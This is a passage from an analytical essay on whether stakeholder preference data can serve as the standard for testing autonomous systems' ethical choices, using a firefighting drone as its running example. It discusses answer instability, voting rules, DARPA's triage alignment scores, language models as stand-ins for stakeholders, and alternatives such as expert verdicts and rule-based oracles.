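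Keswani and colleagues found that models fitted to a person's answers in two different sessions agreed less as the time between the sessions grew. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but it suggests that some of the change accumulated. If people were only wavering around a fixed view, models fitted to their first and fifth sessions should agree as well as models fitted to their first and second.

They divided the participants into four groups, according to whether each person was above or below the median on the stability of repeated answers and on agreement between the models of successive sessions:

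| Repeated answers | Session models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied on fewer features |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They relied on fewer features, after a more complex start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They kept using many features, but changed the weights |

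The people who came to rely on fewer features may have grown tired and stopped reading the rest, or they may have worked out, after a few hundred choices, what mattered to them. An engineer should prefer their early answers if they were tired, and their later ones if they had worked out what mattered. Those who were unstable on both measures may have still been forming a view, judged each case afresh, or answered partly at random. They answered faster than the group that was unstable only on repeated questions, which suggests they deliberated less but doesn't show which explanation is right.

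The choice could determine whether a system passes. A resident might consider the chemical, the fire and the number of children nearby in her first session, but only the fire in her last. A drone that prioritizes the fire might then match 70% of her first answers and 90% of her last. An evaluator who assumes she learned would approve the drone, while one who assumes she got tired would reject it.

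How to treat a change in residents' answers also depends on why they are consulted. If their answers are evidence of what is right, or if informed and reflective preferences make a choice right, a change should count when it comes from better understanding but not when it comes from tiredness. If the aim is legitimacy, what residents accept now may matter more than what they thought before. Stable answers can also be unsound, because people who have adapted to a lack of options may keep giving the same answer.

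Keswani and colleagues also trained models to predict participants' choices. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also became more frequent as the number of questions since training grew, so a standard fitted to such people can go out of date within days. They tested laypeople over two weeks at most, and expect that longer periods might bring larger changes.

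They conclude that choices alone can't reveal why an individual changed. More sessions would show the pattern in greater detail, but either tiredness or learning could still produce it.

### When the method assumes that nobody changes

SEED-SET chooses some of its comparisons for how much they are likely to reveal, a technique called active learning. This reduces the number of questions needed, but it also makes later questions depend on earlier answers. If a stakeholder changes her mind, her old answers still influence the search.

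Keswani and colleagues simulated this problem in a 2024 paper on active learning. They created artificial respondents who judged each option by a weighted sum of its features, and changed the weights after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some respondents switched to using only their most important feature, some from one feature to many, and some to entirely new weights. They compared two active-learning methods with questions picked at random, and measured how many of 1,000 new choices each method predicted correctly.

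Before the change, both active methods beat random questions. After the change, with five features, a method that uses a Gaussian process, like SEED-SET, usually recovered and overtook random questions again. With ten features and a late change, both active methods often did the same as random questions or worse.

Unstable answers interfered less with active learning when respondents' weights stayed fixed. In one simulation, respondents kept the same weights but sometimes gave the wrong answer, mostly on close calls. The Gaussian process method still needed fewer questions than choosing questions at random. In another, the weights varied from question to question, and active learning had an advantage only if the variation was small. These results matter because an engineer learns most about how a stakeholder trades one harm against another from questions about close calls, and Boerstler and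 colleagues found the least stable answers on those same questions.

The simulations also covered respondents who used features that the method didn't include. As more features were missing, all the methods became less accurate and the advantage of active learning shrank. SEED-SET would have this problem with a resident who cares how the chemical damage is spread across households.

None of these simulations involved real people, and they don't show that SEED-SET would fail with human stakeholders. Its power grid had only four metrics, and active learning worked better with few features. But its experiments relied on GPT-4o following a fixed criterion, so the difficulty didn't arise. A trial with human stakeholders would need random questions for comparison and would need to repeat some questions on later days.

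### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to ask the same question more than once. If a stakeholder gives her usual answer 87% of the time, the majority of three independent answers will match it about 95% of the time. If she gives it only 60% of the time, the majority will match it just 65% of the time. Repetition helps least with the questions on which she is most divided, but the engineer can use the repeated answers to identify those questions.

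It also takes a lot of people's time. Only 29 of the 82 recruits in Boerstler and colleagues' second study gave all 600 answers, and only 132 of the 1,410 recruits in the 2025 study passed the checks and completed all five sessions. People who finish may be unusually patient or interested. A fire department could limit the burden by repeating a few contested questions a week apart, instead of the whole survey.

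Another remedy is to let people say they are undecided. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who considers two patients equally deserving may pick different ones on different days without changing her view. A survey that forces a choice would record this as inconsistency. But "undecided" can also mean that she finds the options too different to compare, or hasn't made up her mind. The engineer can partly separate these cases by improving one option slightly, for example by having the drone contaminate two gardens instead of three. Someone who thought the options exactly equal should now prefer the improved one, while someone who couldn't compare them may still be undecided.

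The drone has to act even when the stakeholder is undecided, so the engineer has to decide how to score those cases. Suppose residents are undecided about 20 of 100 fires and the drone matches them in 70 of the other 80. If either action counts as correct in the undecided cases, the drone scores 90%, but any other drone would receive the same 20 points. Leaving those cases out gives 87.5%, which at least reflects only cases where the drone could have been wrong. The undecided cases are still important under either method, because a choice between two patients or two streets matters to the patients and the people who live there, even when the stakeholder is indifferent.

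The engineer could also ask a resident for her reasons. "I stopped checking the wind because it never changed my answer" is evidence that she learned during the survey, while "I was getting tired" is a reason to discard her later answers. Her reasons could also show that she was thinking of her own garden, or that she wanted to share out the harm after an earlier fire.

People's accounts of their reasons may not match their choices. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions of the 2025 study to rate and rank the features and describe their strategy. These reports differed from the weights inferred from the same people's choices. People may not know what influenced them, or may prefer to give a respectable reason.

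Moral Machine users favoured people of high status in their choices but equality in their slider settings. Awad and colleagues suspected that the choices reflected an implicit bias that those users would be unhappy to see a car act on. If so, an engineer who wants to know what people think is right has good reason to trust the sliders over the choices. On age, Moral Machine users favoured the young in their slider settings, while most of Bigman and Gray's participants asked for equality. Both answers were explicit statements, so the same reasoning can't decide between them.

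## Whose preferences count, how they are combined, and who may answer for them

An engineer who has chosen a good question still has to decide whom to ask. Residents live beneath the firefighting drone, a city pays for it, a crew operates it, and toxicologists and fire scientists know the most about what it does. These groups will probably give different answers, so the choice of group can change the drone's score.

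### Four groups to choose from

Residents have the strongest claim if the aim is legitimacy, because they have to live with the damage. The limits of the affected public are harder to define. If the retardant washes into a river, it also reaches people in the next county, and a survey of the drone's district would miss them.

Paying users are easier to find than other stakeholders. One follow-up to the Moral Machine surveyed Swiss vehicle customers, according to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*. But Bonnefon and colleagues found that people are reluctant to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers. A standard built from customers' answers would therefore probably favour passengers over pedestrians, who have no part in the purchase.

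Operators know what the machine can do and are held responsible when something goes wrong. That responsibility may bias them. A crew that is blamed for every burnt house but never for contaminated soil has a reason to prefer spraying.

Trusted professionals are a natural choice if preferences serve as evidence of what is right, because they know more of the facts. A toxicologist can say how long a fire retardant stays in the soil. But she may be no better than a homeowner at judging whether saving a roof is worth contaminating a garden.

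### Who answered the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine took answers from anyone who visited its website. LaCroix describes it as a multilingual online game, and people who play such games are not representative of road users. Awad and colleagues report that about 490,000 visitors filled in an optional questionnaire about themselves. Most of them were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

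Reweighting can correct part of this imbalance. Suppose 70% of respondents are men, and 60% of the men but only 40% of the women would have the car swerve. The raw figure is 54%, and giving men and women equal total weight lowers it to 50%. But this helps only if the women who answered are typical of the women who didn't, and the website's data can't show whether they are.

The results also varied by region. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three groups by how similar their visitors' answers were. The Western group includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern group consists mainly of Latin American countries, along with France. The preference for sparing the young over the old was much weaker in the Eastern group and much stronger in the Southern group. The Southern group also had a weaker preference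 for sparing humans over pets. All three groups had a similar, moderate preference for sparing people who cross legally.

A car that treated age the way visitors from the Eastern group prefer would therefore score lower against the worldwide average. Countries with more visitors also have more influence on that average. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* treats each country as one voter, which removes this imbalance but gives each person in a small country more influence than each person in a large one.

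### In the Moment, a programme that uses medics as the standard

DARPA, the US military's research agency, chose trusted professionals as the reference group for In the Moment, a programme on battlefield decisions announced in 2022. The main subject is triage, in which a medic with too little time or equipment decides whom to treat first. DARPA planned two years of work on small military units, then 18 months on mass-casualty events. Its teams had to find ways to describe how trusted people decide, score how closely an algorithm matches them, test whether the score predicts trust, and advise on law and ethics.

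The programme describes each medic by a set of attributes, which are tendencies in how a person makes difficult decisions. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, gives risk tolerance and rule following as examples. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four:

- merit focus, or how far a medic considers whether patients are to blame for the situation;
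- affiliation focus, or how far a medic favours patients with ties to the medic's own unit;
- personal safety, or how far medics put their own safety first;
- search or stay, or how far a medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones.

Researchers measure an attribute by giving people short scenarios designed to bring it out. *ALIGN* (2025) describes one in which a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. A language model without special instructions chose to treat the thief first. When the researchers set it to a high level of "moral desert", it chose the other person, on the grounds that he had more moral merit.

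Someone also has to decide what each choice reveals about the person who makes it. For the triage scenarios in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), the researcher who wrote each scenario labelled its answers as high or low on an attribute, and at least one colleague reviewed the labels. The labels describe what kind of medic would choose each answer, not whether the answer is right.

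### The alignment score and the results

Kitware (2025), a software company in the programme, offers a simple alignment score, which is one minus the difference between the target value of an attribute and the average value of the system's choices. If a medic's merit focus is 0.8 and the system's choices average 0.6, the difference is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. Kitware's aligned system scored 31% higher on average than its baseline system.

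A medic who always makes moderate choices can have the same average as one who alternates between extremes. Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, therefore represented each person by a smooth curve that shows how often that person makes choices at each level of an attribute. They compared the medic's curve with the system's using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two curves are identical and grows as they differ more. Earlier, when they used single numbers as targets, scores bunched between about 0.3 and 0.5, even for decisions they had designed to match the target ideally.

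Neither score measures agreement on individual decisions. Suppose a medic favours the blameless patient in only the first five of ten scenarios, and the system does so in only the last five. Their averages and curves are identical, so the system gets perfect scores even though it disagreed with the medic in all ten.

The programme's outcome measure is trust, which Turek defines as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to the system. In the tests, medics see decisions without knowing whether a person or an algorithm made them, then say how far they trust the decision-maker and whether they would delegate to it.

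Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust in their first test, whose 32 participants were medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics. When they repeated the test with clearer scenarios, alignment predicted trust for one attribute, the priority a medic gives to saving as many lives as possible, but not reliably for the other, the priority given to patients' later quality of life. They then reanalyzed the same data with a new way of scoring the attributes, and alignment predicted trust for both. They developed the new scoring after seeing the weak result, so it needs a test on new participants.

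McVay and colleagues tested 64 military medical staff. Trust had a correlation of 0.22 with alignment on a single attribute and 0.23 with alignment on several at once, so differences in alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between an aligned system and a baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. Both results can hold because a slight preference is enough to settle a forced choice. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the programme's goal for its second phase was to raise this figure from 60% to 85%.

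The evidence suggests that medics are somewhat more willing to delegate to a system that shares their priorities. But *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that rational delegation also depends on how accurate the system's beliefs are and which actions it can take. A medic might trust a system because it shares her priorities, even though it is poor at judging who will survive.

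Hiding the source of the decisions keeps medics' attitudes to AI from influencing their answers, but a medic who is willing to delegate to an unnamed colleague may not be willing to delegate to a machine. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes a British trial, using the programme's methods, in which the organisers told medics only afterwards that they had been judging an AI.

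The alignment score does not include the casualties' preferences. A medic with a high merit focus may prefer a system that makes the thief wait, even though the thief is more badly hurt, and the score rewards a system for copying that preference. But a medic's tendency to favour the deserving or their own unit may need correcting, because the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which armed forces treat the wounded.

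### When a vote has no clear winner

An engineer who has chosen whose preferences count still needs an aggregation rule, which turns many people's preferences into one collective choice. Suppose 100 residents rank three responses to a fire: spraying at full strength, spraying a diluted mixture, and waiting. They fall into three groups, one of which prefers waiting and thinks a diluted spray contaminates gardens without putting out the fire.

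| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Full strength | Diluted | Wait |
| 35 | Diluted | Wait | Full strength |
| 25 | Wait | Full strength | Diluted |

Residents prefer full strength to diluted by 65 to 35, and diluted to waiting by 75 to 25. But they prefer waiting to full strength by 60 to 40, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Each resident's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the engineer combines the rankings. Whichever option the drone picks, most residents would have preferred one of the others.

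Other rules do produce a winner, but not the same one. Plurality voting counts only first choices, so full strength wins with 40. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so diluted spraying wins with 110 points, ahead of full strength with 105 and waiting with 85. Whether a drone is right to spray at full strength therefore depends on which of these common rules is used.

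The Borda count also depends on which options the engineer lists. Suppose the engineer adds a fourth option, spraying at full strength in two passes, and every resident ranks it just below spraying at full strength in one pass. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, the one-pass option now wins with 205 points, and diluted spraying and waiting tie on 145, even though nobody has changed their mind about the original three options.

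Kuilman and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, applied Borda voting to Moral Machine data to choose between options when people are unsure which version of an ethical principle is right. The method seemed to work well on average but had a similar weakness, in that the results depended heavily on how the researchers had formulated the principles. They recommend caution, partly because it is also hard to say how confident anyone should be in each version.

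### Why voting rules agree under a model

A theorem by Noothigattu and colleagues seems to remove the problem of choosing a voting rule. It covers every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never makes a winning option lose because someone ranked it higher. Plurality and the Borda count both qualify. The option with the highest typical utility wins or ties for first under all of these rules if people's rankings follow either of two standard models. These are Thurstone-Mosteller, a form of the probit model, and Plackett-Luce, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to longer rankings.

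The proof depends on these models' account of disagreement, in which each option has one typical utility for the whole population and each ranking adds the same kind of random noise to every option. If diluted spraying has a higher typical utility than waiting, then any ranking that places it above waiting is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. Across the population, diluted spraying therefore has at least every advantage that waiting has, so a rule that treats options alike can't choose waiting and reject diluted spraying.

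The 100 residents don't fit this description. Thirty-five rank diluted spraying first, waiting second and full strength third, and nobody holds that ranking with diluted and full strength swapped, which favours diluted spraying. But 40 rank full strength first, diluted second and waiting third, and nobody holds that ranking with the same two swapped, which favours full strength. These residents disagree because they care about different things, but the models treat their differences as noise around a shared view.

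An engineer can still fit the Plackett-Luce model to the residents' pairwise comparisons. The best fit predicts that about 38% will put diluted spraying first, 35% full strength and 27% waiting. Plurality and the Borda count both select diluted spraying under these predictions, although full strength had the most first choices among the actual residents. The agreement between the two rules applies to the model's predicted voters and need not hold for the real ones.

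How much this matters depends on the data. With the Moral Machine answers, Noothigattu and colleagues' summary model usually chose the same option as a vote among the separate models of each visitor, so the simplification may have made little difference there. Fioravanti and colleagues suggest that, because so many rules agree, a designer can cite the merits of all of them to justify a decision. But that defence works only if the people affected disagree in the way the model assumes. Without such an assumption, they point out, majority preferences can form cycles, so no rule can always exclude options that lose to another by a majority.

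The theorem also assumes that every voter counts equally. An engineer who thinks the owner of a threatened house should count for more than a stranger can't use it to decide how much more.

### Sixty residents against forty

Feffer and colleagues, in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what happens to minorities when an engineer averages people's weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues do. Suppose 60 residents care only about reducing fire damage and 40 care only about reducing chemical damage. Averaging gives fire damage a weight of 0.6 and chemical damage 0.4. When one option does less fire damage and the other less chemical damage, the groups disagree, and the averaged formula picks the option the 40 prefer only if the difference in chemical damage is more than 1.5 times the difference in fire damage.

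If every combination of differences is equally likely, as Feffer and colleagues assume, the groups disagree on half of all fires, and the minority gets its way in 37% of those, slightly less than its 40% share of the population. The shortfall grows as the groups become more opposed. If each group's weights are drawn as an arrow, the two arrows here are at right angles. At 150 degrees, a 40% minority would get its way in only 26% of disputes.

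A majority vote on each fire would be worse for the 40 residents, because they would lose every dispute. Averaging is a compromise, but only while everyone answers honestly. The majority could claim to value fire prevention at 0.75 and avoiding chemical damage at −0.67, which would mean they consider contamination good. When the engineer averages these weights with the minority's, the weight on chemical damage becomes zero, and the 60 residents win every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that if both groups answer strategically and reach a stable outcome, the majority always prevails completely, though sometimes no stable outcome exists.

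They assume that everyone in a group has the same preferences and can report weights directly. A residents' association with 60 members could coordinate a false report, which more than a million strangers on a website could hardly do. One remedy is to pick a resident at random for each fire and follow that person's preference. The minority would then prevail in 40% of disputes, and nobody could gain by lying. But the answer key would change each time the engineer drew new names, and a family could lose its house because of a random draw.

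Averaging also works poorly when most people are prejudiced. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) contrasts moral judgement with a famous contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to a true weight that could be checked. In parts of Europe, most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a system that learned from their judgements could inherit those views.

### One pooled score or several

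Suppose a drone follows the pooled standard perfectly, so it scores 100%. Its agreement with each group depends on how the engineer built that standard from the 60 and the 40:

| Pooled standard | Pooled score | Agreement with the 60 | Agreement with the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | 100% | 81% | 69% |
| Majority vote on each fire | 100% | 100% | 50% |

A fire department that saw only the pooled score couldn't tell these drones apart. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a more extreme example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A language model that swapped the two groups' preferences would still match the overall population exactly, because half of all the answers would be A either way.

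Separate scores reveal such errors, but they are less precise. If an engineer surveys 400 residents and half favour spraying, the margin of error is about five percentage points, but for a subgroup of 25 garden owners it is about 20 points. Someone also has to choose the groups, and a division into garden owners and others could hide a disagreement between tenants and landlords.

No drone can fully satisfy both groups, because they disagree on half of the fires and the drone can side with only one of them each time. Their scores therefore can't add up to more than 150%. If the department required at least 65% agreement with each group, the drone that follows averaged weights would pass and the one that follows the majority would fail. Setting that minimum is the kind of moral choice that Baum and Slavkovik think pooling can hide, but here residents can see it and object.

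### Language models as stand-ins

Surveys are slow, so some engineers use an LLM proxy, a large language model that answers comparison questions on behalf of stakeholders. Its answers stand in for the stakeholders' preferences, which already stand in for what is right. Errors can enter at both steps. If residents are right in 80% of fires and the model matches them in 85%, the model could be right in as few as 65%.

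The largest comparison with the Moral Machine, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), covered 52 models from 2023 and 2024. Each model answered between 5,000 and 50,000 dilemmas and had to pick one of two outcomes in each. Proprietary models and larger open ones came relatively close to the average human preferences but often exaggerated them. People spared humans over pets, and larger groups over smaller ones, roughly 80% of the time (effects of about 0.6), while GPT-4 did so about 95% of the time (effects above 0.9).

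When one model replaces many people, it is likely to overstate somewhat how much they agree. If 80% of people would spare the larger group, a model that always gives the majority's answer will spare it 100% of the time. Its answers then show what most people choose but not how many disagree.

Newer model versions weren't reliably closer to human preferences. Two early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians, with an effect of −0.7, and the next version favoured pedestrians just as strongly. People only slightly favoured pedestrians. If an engineer had been using the model as a proxy for stakeholders, whose preferences hadn't changed, switching to the next version would have reversed much of the answer key.

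Bin Ahmad and Takemoto compared the models only with worldwide averages, so their study can't show whether a model can represent a particular group. A more recent paper, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), compares models with a panel of 25 doctors based in the United States. The researchers wrote 50 cases with a language model's help, each with two medically reasonable recommendations that favour different values. In one, a doctor has to decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Doctors reviewed every candidate case and rejected more than half.

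The doctors on the panel disagreed a great deal, splitting at least as evenly as 18 to 7 in half of the cases. The researchers also gave each case to 12 language models, ten times each. In 82% of cases, the typical model made the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. Its answers were no more varied on the cases that divided the doctors (the average correlation between variation and disagreement was almost exactly zero).

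This consistency isn't a fault in itself. Each doctor answered only once, and some might have been just as consistent if asked again. When Chandak and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to patients' autonomy, patients' interests, the avoidance of harm and justice, most models fell within the range of the individual doctors. These estimates are rough, because when other doctors labelled which values each recommendation served, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time. But they suggest that a model answers much as one doctor might, so it would be a mistake to treat ten answers from the same model as those of ten doctors.

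Telling a model to answer as a member of a group may not help. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can respond to a demographic label by drawing on stereotypes instead of what members of the group have said. A model told to answer as an elderly garden owner might become more protective of gardens, even if elderly garden owners are no more protective of them than other people.

### Applying a criterion and predicting a person

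For a language model, applying a written rule is a different task from predicting somebody's view. In the SEED-SET experiments, GPT-4o mostly applied a written rule. An engineer can check such work without consulting any stakeholder, because the rule determines the right answer.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) reports a check of this kind for emergency triage, using 1,248 case variants. The researchers told models how bad it is to miss an emergency compared with raising a false alarm, then compared each model's decisions with its own probability estimates. For example, if missing an emergency is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the model should raise the alarm whenever it estimates the probability of an emergency at above 10%. More capable models generally followed the stated priority better. All the Claude models adjusted their decisions in the right direction, but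 generally not far enough. The researchers conclude that the technique is useful but not guaranteed to work.

When no priority was stated, the models used their own, which ranged from moderately to strongly cautious and were hard for clinicians to anticipate. An engineer who leaves part of a criterion unstated therefore leaves that part to the model's preferences.

Kitware's language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute. A separate, simple formula then picks the option closest to the target, which can come from measurements of a real medic. The language model can still rate an option wrongly, but it doesn't have to infer what the medic values.

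An engineer who uses a model as a proxy for people's views needs to compare its predictions with those people's actual answers, and its accuracy with a baseline. If residents choose to spray in 75% of their answers, a proxy that always predicts "spray" will match 75% of them, so one that matches 78% is only three percentage points better. The engineer should also test whether the proxy can predict when residents would wait, separately for each group it is meant to represent.

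### What has to accompany a score

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results for AI models in general and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

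A score against people's preferences needs further details, because it has no meaning apart from the people who supplied the answers. Suppose an engineer reports that the drone agreed with residents in 81 of 100 fires. A fire department would need at least the following, shown here with invented entries:

| Detail | Entry for the drone |
|---|---|
| Population | 240 adults living under the flight path, out of 900 invited at random; no language model answered for them |
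| Question | "What ought the drone to do?", with the option of rejecting both actions |
| Date | Two sessions, in March and April 2026 |
| Aggregation rule | Majority vote on each fire, one vote per person |
| Disagreement | 30 fires split residents 60 to 40 or closer; the drone agreed with garden owners in 64 fires |

Each entry could change how the department interprets the 81%. The 660 people who didn't reply may have different views, and a question about what residents want might have drawn different answers. The date matters because opinions change, especially after a serious fire. If a language model had answered, the department would also need its version and instructions, and a comparison of its answers with those of real residents.

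How serious the 19 mismatches are depends on how much residents disagreed about those fires. If residents were closely split on all 19, the drone's choice matched that of a large minority each time. If nine in ten residents agreed on each one, the department should find out the reason for the mismatches before the drone flies.

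## Whether another standard would do better

A fire department could accept every objection to preference data and still use them, because it has to test the drone somehow and knows of nothing better. This practical justification needs no theory of how residents' preferences relate to what is right. Its steps are:

1. Evaluators must test a system's ethical behaviour before anyone uses it.
2. They have no ground truth to test it against.
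3. They can collect preference data.
4. No available standard is better.
5. They should therefore use preference data.

Evaluators can collect preferences, although informed and stable ones take far more effort to collect than clicks on a website. It is harder to show that no other standard is better. An engineer would normally compare two answer keys by checking both against the right answers, but here nobody has them. She can still ask which errors each standard would reveal and what she would have to assume to trust it. She can also use different standards within the same test, since the law might settle some of the fire cases and residents' answers others.

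### Declining to give an ethical score

A department can evaluate a drone without giving it an ethical score. It could publish the chemical damage, the fire damage and any broken rules for each test fire, and let the people who approve the drone judge whether the results are acceptable. SEED-SET already separates such measurements from a stakeholder's judgement of them. The department could also restrict the drone so that fewer hard choices arise. Aspen's drones are not allowed to fly over populated areas for now, which should prevent most choices between households.

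A weak standard can be better or worse than none, depending on what the department would do without it. If it would launch the drone anyway, a rough test that exposes some bad choices is an improvement. If it would keep a firefighter at the controls until the drone scored well, a misleading score could remove a useful safeguard. The practical justification must therefore also assume that the department will decide better with the score than without it, since even the best available standard could be too poor to rely on.

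Declining to give a score also has a drawback, because whoever approves the drone still has to weigh chemical damage against fire damage, and will probably do so by their own preferences. Residents can hold a fire chief to account for that decision, but they can't inspect the weights the chief used. The drone's software also contains weights of some kind, which will govern how it fights every fire, whether or not anyone has tested them.

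### Expert verdicts

The department could instead ask ethicists what the drone should do. Schuster and Kilov describe MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a professional medical ethicist. For each case, the ethicist rated how strongly each possible response engaged four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and marked the right response. The program then looked for a rule that explained all the ethicist's verdicts. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

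Schuster and Kilov quote Peter Singer's argument for the authority of moral philosophers. Singer argues that people who know moral concepts and arguments, and who have time to gather information and think, should reach sound conclusions more often than other people. This claim that ethicists are more reliable judges needs the same support as the claim that residents' preferences are evidence of what is right.

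Ethicists disagree. In a survey of 824 US bioethicists reported in *Bioethicists Today* (2024), respondents' general moral commitments predicted their views on particular issues, so a department that appointed five ethicists would partly determine their verdicts by choosing whom to appoint. The respondents were divided over paying blood donors and over medical aid in dying, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute. *Bioethicists' Perspectives on Ethical Research* reports some consensus on research ethics. Agreement between people with opposed moral theories is stronger evidence than agreement between people who share one, but bioethicists are less diverse than the US population and may share some mistakes.

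Experts can disagree, as doctors do. But when two dermatologists disagree about a mole, a biopsy can show which of them was right, and over time their records show whom to trust. Schuster and Kilov point out that moral disputes have no such check, so nobody can reliably identify the moral experts in advance. Colleagues trust the medics in DARPA's triage programme, but that trust isn't a record of correct moral verdicts.

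This objection applies to ethicists' authority, not to their arguments. Suppose an ethicist notices that the drone protects one garden because its owner didn't consent, but contaminates another whose owner also refused. Anyone can check this, so the department can benefit from the point without deferring to her.

### When a language model's advice outscores an ethicist's

One apparent way to test ethicists' standing is to have people compare their advice with someone else's. Danica Dillion and colleagues did this in a study published in 2025, using advice from the language model GPT-4o and from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reported from the preprint that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas without knowing that some of it came from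 an AI. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language, which could partly explain its ratings. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), people rated GPT-4's moral explanations above those of undergraduates. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the model's apparent superiority to its style.

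Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, reduced the difference in style by giving GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. Their raters included 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Overall, raters found the two sources similarly useful, and those who had to choose picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, too few to rule out an even split. In a second experiment, 53.2% preferred the human's advice when the advice was labelled by source, and 46.3% did when it was not. The advice was the same in both conditions, so the labels presumably caused the difference.

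Such ratings can help to predict whether people will follow advice, or whether a department could introduce it without protest. They are much weaker evidence that the advice is correct. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that crowd workers who judge a case casually are more reliable than Appiah, and Terwiesch says that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good.

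People can sometimes recognise a good argument that they couldn't have produced, so the ratings may still be some evidence of quality. But these studies rely on that ability without testing it. A department that used ratings of advice to choose between an ethicist and a language model would again be relying on what people prefer.

### Rules and law

A department could also write down what the drone must and must not do. Software testers call whatever decides whether a program's output is correct a test oracle. Akintunde, Brandão and colleagues (2023), in *On Testing Ethical Autonomous Decision-Making*, propose an oracle made of explicit ethical rules or values, which stakeholders can correct. An engineer first drafts this ethical model from laws, guidelines or examples that stakeholders have judged. Testing then proceeds in a loop:

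1. A generator looks for scenarios that are likely to expose violations or bring the model's principles into conflict.
2. The system acts in each scenario, and an analyser passes or fails its action according to the model.
3. Stakeholders review a selection of passes and failures and mark the verdicts they disagree with.
4. A learning program adjusts the model to fit their corrections, and the loop repeats until they have no more.

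The researchers' example is a driverless car in the way of an ambulance. Blocking the ambulance has a value of −1, damaging another car −0.5, and hitting a person −2. An action passes if its value is no more than a set tolerance, say 0.2, below that of the best available action. If the car could let the ambulance through by damaging another car, blocking the ambulance fails because it is 0.5 worse than the best action. If the car could let the ambulance through only by hitting a person, blocking the ambulance passes because it is the best action.

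Stakeholders in this framework respond to what the system did and to the verdict on it. This is closer to the evaluator's question than a choice between two abstract outcomes. The stakeholders also don't have to agree. Each can develop a separate model, use it to test someone else's system, and discuss the failures with the other stakeholders. Akintunde and colleagues particularly want to help groups that have little power over how companies design such systems. In 2023 the framework was still a proposal, and they had not yet built a working version for vehicles.

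The loop ends when stakeholders agree with the verdicts, even if the system still fails many tests. Their agreement covers only the verdicts they saw. If a resident reviews 40 random verdicts from a large set and accepts them all, she might still reject up to about 7% of the rest (at 95% confidence).

Traffic law requires the car to give way to ambulances and to avoid collisions, but it doesn't supply the values of −1 for blocking an ambulance and −0.5 for scraping a parked car, which Akintunde and colleagues call a rough indication of relative importance. If the values are added together, the car should block the ambulance rather than scrape three parked cars (−1.5), even if the patient will die, a result that nobody may have intended. A stakeholder who objects is supplying a weight that the rules lacked, so her preferences become the standard where the rules conflict.

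Many official documents are also too vague to test against, a criticism Parashar and colleagues make of guidelines such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Even precise rules may cover only some cases. Suppose the law settles what the drone must do in 30 of 100 test fires, for instance because spraying would poison a reservoir, and the drone obeys it in all 30. Its perfect legal record doesn't show how it should weigh gardens against houses in the other 70.

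In the cases they cover, though, rules have two advantages over a survey. An evaluator can use them to fail a drone for discriminating even when most residents would approve, and laws passed by an elected legislature have some authority because they have already been through a public process.

### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

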